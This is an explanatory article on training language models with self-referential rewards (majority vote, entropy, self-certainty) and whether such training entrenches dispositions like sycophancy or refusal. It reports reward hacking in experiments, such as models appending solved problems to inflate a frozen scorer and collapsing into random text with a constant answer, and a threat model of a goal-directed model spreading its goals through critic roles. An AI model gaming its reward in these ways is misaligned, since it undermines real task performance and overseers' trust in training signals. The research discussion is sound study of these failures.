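# Does training an AI model on its own confidence or agreement entrench its dispositions?

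## What does it mean to train a model on its own confidence or agreement?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. With the weights fixed, every possible answer has some probability. Researchers therefore treat the model as a probability distribution over answers and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

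In reinforcement learning, a training program samples several complete answers, called rollouts, from the model and gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. It then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with high rewards more likely and the others less likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a source outside the model, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a suite of tests.

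Some methods don't use the outside standard. They compute the reward only from the model's own outputs or probabilities, such as how confident it was or how often its answers agreed. Many papers call this an intrinsic reward, though "self-referential reward" is more literal. These methods are attractive because answer keys are expensive, and nobody has them for the hardest problems. The worry is that a reward that strengthens correct arithmetic might also strengthen the model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies across many prompts, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes or refusing requests that sound dangerous. A model with a disposition puts a lot of probability on answers of one kind, and the reward favours probable answers.

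### One round on one question

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this sort, test-time reinforcement learning. It is called "test-time" because the model trains on the same questions it has to answer, without their solutions. A problem used in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) can illustrate one round. A family orders a 10-dollar appetizer and four entrees at 20 dollars each, then adds a 20% tip, and the model has to work out the total. Of three sampled answers, two give the correct total of 108 dollars, and the third gives 96 because it leaves out the appetizer.

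Under TTRL, a program extracts the final number from each rollout and counts how often each answer appears. The most common answer, 108, becomes the pseudo-label, the model's own answer that training treats as correct. (Papers call this a majority vote, though the winning answer only needs more votes than any other.) Each rollout that ends in 108 gets a reward of 1, and the remaining one gets 0. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then subtracts the group's mean reward, here 2/3, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.47. This gives the two rollouts that reached 108 about +0.7 each and the third about −1.4. The program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the first two slightly more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the third slightly less. The next pass uses the updated weights to generate new rollouts and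 takes a new vote. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 rollouts per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them.

This calculation never uses the true answer. If two of the three rollouts had forgotten the appetizer, the same steps would have pushed the model towards 96 just as strongly.

Most of the rewards can be correct even when the model's vote is usually wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was right only 37% of the time at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how widely the model's answers varied. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so even when that answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and correctly earned 0.

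The 92% somewhat overstates how well the method works. Where the vote is wrong, every rollout that earns a 1 is wrong too, and the update strengthens those rollouts. Normalisation magnifies their effect. If one rollout in six matches the vote, it gets a weight of about +2.2, while the other five get about −0.45 each. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) describes the worst case as concentrated error, in which a systematic mistake becomes the most common answer. The vote then penalises the correct minority, and repeated updates can amplify the mistake.

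### Agreement rewards and certainty rewards

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort self-referential rewards into two families. Agreement rewards (their term is "ensemble-based") need several rollouts of the same question. Written out, the majority-vote reward is

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{ans}(y)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=a]\Big]$$

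which is 1 if $y$ ends in the most common answer among the $N$ rollouts and 0 otherwise. It works only where a program can extract answers and compare them, which suits mathematics and rules out essays. A method called EMPO, from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), relaxes that requirement. It sorts the rollouts into clusters by meaning and rewards each one with its cluster's share of the whole group:

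$$r(x,y)=\frac{|C(y)|}{G}$$

where $C(y)$ is the cluster that contains $y$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts. Suppose six of eight rollouts refuse a request, in whatever words, and two comply in much the same way. Each refusal would earn 0.75 and each compliant answer 0.25. Dispositions show up in prose more than in final numbers, so this variant is the easier one to imagine acting on them. The EMPO paper itself warns that the objective permits trivial solutions, such as fitting to a confident but wrong cluster without careful reasoning.

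Certainty rewards need only a single rollout, because they look at the probabilities along the way. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) the only reward is negative token entropy:

$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Entropy, $H$, measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all of it. The reward is therefore highest when the model had hardly any doubt at any step. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, prefer a measure called self-certainty, and their method, Intuitor, has no other reward:

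$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score rises as the model's predicted distribution gets further from uniform.

Entropy usually falls as self-certainty rises, but near certainty entropy approaches its minimum of zero while self-certainty can keep rising without limit. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, with probability 0.97 on one and 0.01 on each of the rest. The entropy is about 0.17 and the self-certainty about 2.1. If the three unlikely tokens fall to 0.001 each, entropy drops to 0.02 and self-certainty rises to 3.8. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty because earlier work had found it less biased towards long answers than entropy-based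 measures, not because it has no upper limit.

Some methods combine confidence and agreement. CoRE, for example, links rollouts that reach the same answer, weights each link by how similar their reasoning is and how confident the model is, and rewards the rollouts that best support one another.

### Rubrics and outside checks

"Self-rewarding" refers to different training methods in different papers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses it for a pure certainty reward, the log-probability of an answer under the current model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model writes four candidate answers to a prompt and is then instructed to grade each one on a written five-point scale that covers qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity. The program averages three gradings per answer, pairs the best-scoring answer with the worst, and trains the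 model to prefer the better one. The next version of the model then produces and grades the next batch. The initial training data included 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. A model fine-tuned on the human-written examples produced the gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had.

Anthropic's method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), relies more on explicit standards. A model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to about ten short principles, and then a model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. Those judgments were used to train a separate preference model, which supplied the reward. The written principles and a few worked examples were the only human supervision for harmlessness, but the method still used human labels for helpfulness.

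Rubric-based grading falls between self-referential and external rewards. Unlike a vote, a rubric's text comes from outside the model, so an answer that is confident and typical of the model can still break a written rule. But a model applies the rubric, so errors that model consistently misses can still be rewarded.

A reward that uses no human labels isn't necessarily self-referential. He et al. class as external a group of methods that reward a model for predicting the next token of ordinary unlabelled text. The correct token comes from the text, which was fixed before the model made its guess.

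### In what sense the model changes itself

When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own rollouts, its current weights determine which answers it produces. An external reward then determines which of those answers become more likely. If the reward is instead based on the model's own confidence or agreement, the current weights determine that too, and so set the direction in which the model changes. Zhao and colleagues call this a "self-reinforcing learning loop".

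Training a model on its own confidence or agreement is self-modification in a weak sense. People write the training program, pick the prompts and decide when to stop. The model need not intend the change or have any information that it is being trained.

The published loops also have some outside standards. An anchor is anything that holds a training loop to a standard the current model does not set, and "unanchored" is best treated as a matter of degree. TTRL depends on a supply of questions and a rule for extracting answers. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses how strongly the outcome depends on the test data, so whoever supplies the prompts can steer the loop well or badly. Intuitor penalizes moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it stood at the start, though the default weight on that penalty is only 0.005. The scheme in *Why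 Self-Rewarding Works* resets its reference model to the current model every round, so the reference drifts along with the model it is meant to restrain. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping a small set of questions with known answers, used only to decide when to stop.

Freezing part of the loop does not necessarily make it safer, because the model in training can learn to exploit weaknesses in a scorer that doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues tried using a frozen copy of the starting model to compute the self-certainty scores. Around the hundredth update, the model in training began adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. In their runs, this did not happen when the evolving model did the scoring.

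### From pseudo-labels to label-free reinforcement learning

The idea predates language models and, according to He and colleagues, comes from work on image and text classifiers. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimisation, which pushes a classifier's predictions towards certainty, in 2004. Lee and colleagues proposed high-confidence pseudo-labels in 2013. With this method, a classifier labels unlabelled examples, then trains on its most confident labels as if they were true. Both methods assume that the boundary between two categories runs through regions with few examples, so that making predictions more certain should move the classifier's boundary into those regions. Where the assumption fails, the classifier trains on its own mistakes. Researchers named this confirmation bias, and by 2020 Arazo and colleagues had evidence that naive pseudo-labelling could make image classifiers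 worse.

Voting among a language model's own answers was first used to improve accuracy without training. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method and suggested training on the results as future work. Huang and colleagues did so within months. They sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question from a 540-billion-parameter model, kept every chain that reached the most common answer, and trained the model to imitate those chains. With voting at test time, accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They also found, on the GSM8K training questions, that the most common answer was more often correct when a larger share of chains reached it. All later agreement rewards depend on some version of that correlation.

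A safety objection followed in January 2023, when a user of the forum LessWrong posted *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*. The post considered Huang's method and Constitutional AI together and argued that training a model on its own outputs could amplify its existing flaws, in alignment as well as in capability. In its worst scenario, a model with long-term goals and some awareness of its training uses the role of critic to pass those goals on. The post acknowledged that experiments so far had shown more benefit than harm. It relied on the classifier literature and reported no experiment of its own, so it is only an early statement of the hypothesis.

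In 2025, the single pass became a continuing loop. TTRL and EMPO appeared in April, followed in May by Intuitor, the work of Shafayat and colleagues, and several papers on entropy. One of these, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimisation in the later training of language models. Nearly all of this work measured reasoning, mostly in mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledged that agreement is only a proxy for correctness and that a model can raise it by becoming consistently wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues have since revived the term confirmation bias from earlier work on classifiers, writing in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the vote often induces it.

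As of October 2026, researchers have refined these methods in many ways but changed their core little. *MS-TTRL* (2026) finds that answer frequency is still central to most test-time methods, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) begins with the question of whether rewarding average self-certainty brings lasting gains.

### What "entrench" can mean

Suppose a model sides with mistaken users on 40% of prompts. After many rounds of training on its own agreement, the rate may be 70%. Measuring the rate before and after training is enough to show that the disposition has grown. Growth is the outcome the mechanism most readily suggests, because He and colleagues find that self-referential rewards sharpen a model, meaning that they move probability towards outputs it already favours.

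The rate may also stay at 40%, which is persistence, not entrenchment. This can still matter, because different training might have removed the habit over the same period. Finding out whether it would have requires a comparison run.

The rate may also stay at 40% while the habit becomes harder to remove, so that a correction that would once have worked now fails or needs many more examples. Measuring the rate before and after training can't detect this. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something close to it for mathematical answers, and describes the damage as irreversible once the vote has settled on a wrong answer. But that claim is about a model still training on its own votes, where a right answer that no longer appears among the rollouts can't be rewarded. To test resistance to outside correction, researchers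 would have to train against the disposition afterwards and compare the effort with what the same correction takes in a model that was never trained on its own votes.

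## What does one round of such training do to a model's preferences?

For majority voting, a short calculation gives the effect of one round on one question. He and colleagues start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that model $\pi$ gives to prompt $x$. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the number $\beta$ sets its price. The size of the departure is the KL divergence:

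$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as $\pi$ shifts probability to answers that are rarer under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, that this answer gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, and that $\beta$ is 1. A model that stays at 60% scores 0.60. A model at 80% gets an average reward of 0.80 minus a penalty of 0.09, for a score of 0.71. A model at 100% gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.51, for a score of 0.49. The score is highest close to 80%.

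In general, the maximum lies at

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the subtracted part is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$.) So the reward only reweights what the reference model already does. An answer with zero probability stays at zero however good it is.

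With majority voting there are just two weights. Rollouts that end in the majority answer get $e^{1/\beta}$ and all others get 1. If $p$ is the majority answer's share before the update and $p'$ its share afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1.

### Moving and fixed references

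A share of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. One full round raises them to about 4.1 to 1, or 80%. The effect of a second round depends on the reference model. If the training program replaces the reference with the current model, the penalty starts again from zero and the odds grow by the same factor. If the program keeps the original reference, the second round has the same rewards and penalty as the first, so it has the same optimum and the share stays at 80%.

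| Rounds completed | Share if the reference moves | Share if the reference is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 92% | 80% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% |

For majority voting, "unanchored" means that each round's optimum depends only on the current model, so nothing limits the total change over many rounds. With a fixed reference, the odds can never exceed $e^{1/\beta}$ times their starting value.

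How much that ceiling restrains training depends on $\beta$. A value of 1 is convenient for an example, but He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default runs, and when they tested one they set $\beta$ to 0.005. At that value, the odds can grow to $e^{200}$ times their starting value, so an answer that began at 7% could reach almost exactly 100% before the penalty stopped it. In practice, a single round has a small effect mainly because the program takes only a small step towards the optimum.

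The same formula applies if the 108-dollar restaurant bill is replaced with a prompt in which a user states a mistaken belief. If 60% of the rollouts agree with the mistake and 40% correct it, three rounds with a moving reference and $\beta=1$ raise agreement to 97%. If 60% had corrected the user instead, the same three rounds would have raised correction to 97%, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is true or whether giving it is good.

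For prose, where EMPO's reward replaces the vote, He and colleagues derive an optimum that weights each rollout by $e^{\text{share}/\beta}$, where "share" is the fraction of rollouts in its cluster. Minority rollouts now get some reward too, so sharpening starts more slowly. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting split of 60% agreement and 40% correction, the first round multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2}$, an increase of 22%. If the reference is updated each round, the share of agreement goes from 60% to 65, 71 and then 79%. Each round widens the gap between the two rewards, so the next round shifts the odds more.

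### Does the majority answer always reach 100%?

Theorem 1 of He et al. covers repeated rounds of training, each with one vote and one update, and with the current model as the reference. Under these conditions, the majority answer's share converges to 100%, and the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, so in the limit the model gives only the answer that won the first vote. The rollouts that lead to this answer keep their initial relative probabilities, so in theory majority voting determines the answer without changing the mix of wordings behind it.

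The paper's main text assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its share rises every round. These assumptions don't guarantee that the share converges to 100%. For example, a share that runs 60%, 70%, 75%, 77.5% and so on rises forever without passing 80%, and a loop with a fixed reference and $\beta=1$ does almost exactly this if each update covers half the remaining distance to the optimum. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. With that condition and a moving reference, the share converges to 100%.

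The stated rate also requires every update to go all the way to its optimum, and even then it holds only near the end. In the worked example, where every update does so, the minority's share falls to 49% of its previous size in the first round, 42% in the second and 39% in the third, and the ratio gradually approaches $e^{-1}$, or 37%. If each update covered a tenth of the distance to its optimum, the eventual ratio would be 94%.

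Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, which proposes CoVo, a reward based on how consistently the steps of a solution point to its answer. Their proposition is that majority voting drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not the answer is right. The proof leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that the most likely answer wins every vote. It then concludes that the probability approaches 1 because it keeps rising and cannot exceed 1. As with the rising share, this doesn't follow, because the probability could level off below 1. *Co-RL* (2026) supplies the missing step for a simplified question with one right and one wrong answer. Unless the two answers are evenly split, the average push towards the favoured answer is never zero while both survive, so the share can settle only at 0 or 100%.

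He and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a model on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The leading answer's share began at between 7% and 15%, rose at every one of the first ten steps, and was at least 98.5% after fifty. On the problem where the share started lowest, the answer's odds grew by about 16% per step on average. That is far less than the 2.7-fold increase in the worked example, but it was enough for the answer to dominate after fifty steps.

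Under GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, the bonus for each rollout that supports the majority shrinks towards zero as the majority grows, while the penalty for each dissenting rollout grows (*JURY-RL*, 2026). When seven of eight rollouts agree, each of the seven gets a weight of about +0.4 and the eighth gets −2.6. When all eight agree, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the vote produces no update towards any answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that, if the KL penalty does not dominate the reward, this collapsed state is absorbing and locally stable, meaning that a model that reaches it stays there and a model close to it moves back towards it.

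### Close votes are partly a lottery

The assumption that the same answer wins every vote is reasonable with 1,024 rollouts, but much less so with the eight that He and colleagues used in their ordinary runs. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 45% of the time, that answer wins a vote of three rollouts about 43% of the time, a vote of eight about 39% (with ties broken at random) and a vote of 64 about 21%. Its chance of winning falls below one in a thousand only with about a thousand rollouts.

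When the less likely answer wins a vote, it becomes more likely to win the next one. If the 45% answer wins once and the program makes a full update with $\beta=1$, its share rises to 69%, and it then wins the next vote of three 77% of the time. Smaller updates weaken this effect because many votes take place before the shares have moved far, so lucky wins on both sides partly cancel. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that the model converges to its most likely initial answer if every update uses the exact average over all possible votes. The theorem explicitly excludes randomly sampled votes, which real training uses.

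Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the odds of an upset. Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between the two leading answers, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and let $\eta$ be the effective step size. If every answer has its own adjustable score, then for small steps

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

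where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Cutting the step size to a quarter halves the noise, so slower training favours the initial leader more reliably. In one simulated example with groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. The lead usually changed hands for the last time long before either answer came to dominate.

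In a neural network the answers share weights, so an update that lowers one answer's score also moves the others. Hwang and colleagues find that this can determine which of two closely matched answers wins, even without chance playing a part. If the leading answer's score is strongly tied to those of the weak answers, it falls as they do, and the runner-up overtakes it. By measuring these ties before training, they predicted the winners better than a simple statistical model fitted to the actual results. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but they tested only small models on ten-option questions answered with a single letter, with no KL penalty.

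In the runs continued for 300 steps, once an answer reached 95%, it kept its lead on all 1,792 questions where this happened. It is not always harmful for the runner-up to overtake the initial leader. For the smallest Qwen model in the study, the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. The model's initial preference usually wins when it is clear, but when the top answers are nearly tied, two training runs from the same model can lock in opposite answers.

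### Sharpening whole responses

The vote treats all rollouts with the same final answer alike. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, instead study a reward for whole responses. They ask why a model should improve when training on its own judgments adds no information. They answer that a model's most probable response may be good and still seldom appear, because a huge number of other responses share the remaining probability. Scoring a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one can be computationally very hard. Training can sharpen the model so that its most probable response becomes common.

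In the version they analyse, the reward is the log-probability of the response under a frozen base model, which also serves as the reference. Put into the general formula, this gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, training squares the probability of each response and rescales the results to add up to 1. As $\beta$ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely response.

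Squaring the probability of each response can favour a less common behaviour over a more common one if the less common behaviour has fewer phrasings. For example, a model might refuse a request 30% of the time, always in the same words, and comply 70% of the time in seven different wordings, each with a probability of 10%. A majority vote would favour compliance. Squaring the probabilities gives the refusal a weight of 0.09 and each of the seven compliant responses a weight of 0.01, so the refusal's share of the total rises to 56%.

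Huang, Block and colleagues also show when sharpening is difficult. It needs more samples when the most likely response is rarer, because the model must generate that response before training can reinforce it. They call this the coverage condition. Their guarantee for the reinforcement-learning version also requires a margin, meaning that the top response must be more probable than the runner-up by some fixed factor, and it requires more samples as that margin narrows. Whether sharpening improves the model is a separate, empirical question. On six reasoning tasks, they drew 50 responses and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step, apparently because probability and quality go together on these tasks.

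Their process stops because the base model never changes. If training continues in a loop, the result depends on which models are updated. With $\beta=1$ and everything frozen, the exponent reaches 2 and stays there. If the current model supplies the score while the reference stays fixed, the exponent runs 2, 3, 4 and so on without limit. If both are updated, it runs 2, 4, 8. A fixed reference is therefore a weaker safeguard here than in majority voting, where the reward is at most 1. Here, the gap in log-probability between a likely and an unlikely response keeps widening as the scoring model sharpens. In this calculation, when the current model supplies the score, a fixed reference stops the exponent from growing without limit only if $\beta$ is greater than 1.

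The certainty rewards used in practice usually average over tokens, which weakens the effect of each round on long responses. For the average log-probability, He and colleagues derive an exponent of $1+1/(\beta|y|)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $\beta=1$ and a response of 100 tokens, the exponent is 1.01. Token entropy and self-certainty are even less direct, because neither depends on the probability of the token the model sampled.

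All of these rewards can change phrasing even when the final answer stays the same. A familiar phrase or a repeated sentence makes the next token easy to predict, so predictable writing can increase the reward. He and colleagues found that training with the two entropy-based rewards they tested led to repetitive text. Training with a reward equal to the raw probability of the response led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability.

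The theory is also less complete for this family. He and colleagues offer a proof sketch for rewards that rise with a response's probability, but they say it does not cover self-certainty. An improbable response can score well on self-certainty if the model was nearly certain of the next token at many positions. They still expect self-certainty to sharpen the model because it rewards concentrated predictions, but they have not proved that it favours the responses that were most likely at the start.

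### From one prompt to a disposition

Theorem 1 describes the model's answers to one prompt, but a disposition spans many prompts, and sharpening each one separately can raise, lower or preserve it. Suppose that a model sides with mistaken users 40% of the time overall. If the rate is 40% on every such prompt, correcting the user wins every clear vote, and three full rounds with a moving reference and $\beta=1$ cut the rate to 3%. If the rate is 60% on half the prompts and 20% on the other half, the same three rounds raise the overall rate to 49%, because the model comes to agree almost always on the first half and almost never on the second. If the model always agrees on two-fifths of the prompts and never on the rest, nothing changes. The vote amplifies the most common behaviour on each prompt, so an average rate measured before training is not enough to predict which way the disposition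 will move.

Even this calculation assumes that prompts do not affect one another, but a single set of weights produces all the answers, so an update made for one question shifts the responses to others. The formulas have no term for that influence, so they cannot predict whether training on arithmetic answers chosen by vote will make a model more deferential to mistaken users, or how it will behave on prompts outside the training set.

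## When does self-agreement improve answers, and when does it collapse?

In mathematics, training on majority votes usually makes a model more accurate at first, then less accurate if training goes on long enough. He et al. tested this pattern by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with no instruction training, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style math problems. One run rewarded answers that matched the majority vote, and another rewarded answers that matched the true answer. They measured accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

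Early in training, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as rewarding agreement with the true answers, and sometimes better. Later, training collapsed, meaning that the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Fewer of the rewards also matched those based on the true answers.

Better training settings delayed collapse but did not prevent it. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even when they combined the most helpful settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that the limit is fundamental. That is a strong conclusion from a sweep on one small model, but other groups have also seen performance rise and then fall in larger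 models.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems. Its accuracy on other competition problems peaked at about twice the starting level after 400 to 600 steps, then fell. That peak was 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. On two other training sets, training on voted answers matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers. But on one of them, MATH-12k, training for more than two passes also led to collapse.

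After collapse, the 7B model wrote an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward. A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. The vote counts only final answers, so the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning before them coherent.

### How the failure depends on the reward

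Majority voting and self-certainty were the slowest to fail of the five rewards that He and colleagues compared. Both got worse gradually, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the data. The other three failed sooner because their formulas reward short or repetitive answers. Averaging over tokens would probably stop the raw-probability reward from favouring short answers, but it rewards repetition, because easily predicted filler raises the average.

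He and colleagues argue that voting holds up because it scores only final answers, so predictable wording earns no reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* points out that a model can still raise its vote reward by making the tokens of a frequent answer more probable, without improving its reasoning. The paper's method leaves those tokens out of the update, so that training acts only on the reasoning, and compares answers in pairs to get finer-grained rewards. Across three models, the method trained more stably than earlier label-free methods and reached accuracy comparable to training on true answers.

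### What happens to a single problem

He and colleagues tested whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes by training the small Qwen3 model on one problem at a time. They picked 25 problems at random and ran 100 updates on each, with eight rollouts per update and the average log-probability of the response as the reward. They checked the model's greedy-decoding answer before and after training.

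On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two problems that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct even though the greedy answer was not, so training pulled the model towards a correct response that already had a high reward. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong. All three cases fit the sharpening account if "what the model favours" means the response with the highest reward rather than the greedy answer.

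The next result is harder to reconcile with that account. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each one separately. Training strengthened the wrong answers, as expected. But on two problems outside the training set, the model's greedy answer went from wrong to right. Sharpening had evidently spread from one problem to others, and it helped where the model's confidence favored the correct answer. However, these two problems were the same ones that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the result shows that sharpening can transfer, but not how often the transfer helps.

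A larger experiment had a similar result. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of 64 samples. They trained the model on these problems, using a vote among eight samples for each. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes were correct, and after step 100 none were. Accuracy on two separate benchmarks still rose, and the model did not collapse.

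A model can therefore become better at mathematics even when almost all its training labels are wrong. This may be partly because the model is learning the expected answer format, which it can learn as well from wrong answers as from correct ones. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains to learning this format.

### How wrong labels produce more wrong labels

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models trained on true answers, on majority-vote pseudo-labels, or on the same pseudo-labels but without the problems where the vote was wrong. With ordinary pseudo-labels, accuracy rose and then fell sharply. The share of correct pseudo-labels had been dropping steadily before accuracy fell. The update strengthened wrong answers, which then won more votes and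 supplied more of the next round's labels. Training was stable when the researchers skipped the wrong labels.

Skipping questions with wrong labels requires the true answers, so masking is a diagnostic test, not a way to train without them. Besides removing individual mistakes, masking removes the reward for the constant answer that Shafayat and colleagues observed. A model that answered "5" to every question would get no reward on most of them, because the program would discard the label wherever 5 was wrong.

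Voting also left a larger gap than the early parity suggests. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 14.7% | 32.0% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 25.4% | 36.5% | 44.6% |

In the smallest model, voting achieved 70% of the improvement that true answers brought. The share was 66% in the middle model and 58% in the largest. Li Wang and colleagues define success as accuracy at the best checkpoint, so a collapse later in the run should not have lowered the voting scores.

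In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once, from the starting model, and trained on those fixed labels. Many of the labels were wrong, but training was much more stable than in the continuing loop and reached comparable accuracy. Together with the 32 wrongly answered problems, this suggests that wrong labels alone are not enough to cause collapse, and that the danger is greater when the labels can keep getting worse.

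### Two sources of voting error

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons a vote can be wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, which they call population-majority bias. Or a less common answer may win a close vote by chance, which they call finite-rollout variation.

For a question with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the chance that one rollout is correct and $m$ the number of rollouts. The probability that the vote differs from the model's more common answer is at most

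$$\exp\!\Big(-2m\big(\rho-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big)$$

Sampling error shrinks quickly as the number of rollouts, $m$, grows. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, more rollouts make the majority vote wrong more often. When each rollout is right 60% of the time, going from three rollouts to 31 lowers the vote's error rate from 35% to 13%. When each rollout is right 40% of the time, the same increase raises the error rate from 65% to 87%.

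Agreement alone doesn't show whether a model is right, since a model that usually gives the same wrong answer produces as lopsided a vote as one that usually gives the right answer. The researchers saw this when they trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME 2025 problems. The average share of rollouts that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, but the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed near zero, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

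### Which runs last

The same study has some of the newest evidence on how often these loops fail. It covers five models and six benchmarks, and each model trained on the questions it was tested on. The researchers fixed the length of training in advance and reported accuracy at the end, so they could not choose a favourable stopping point. Training on majority votes improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Training on negative token entropy collapsed in 11.

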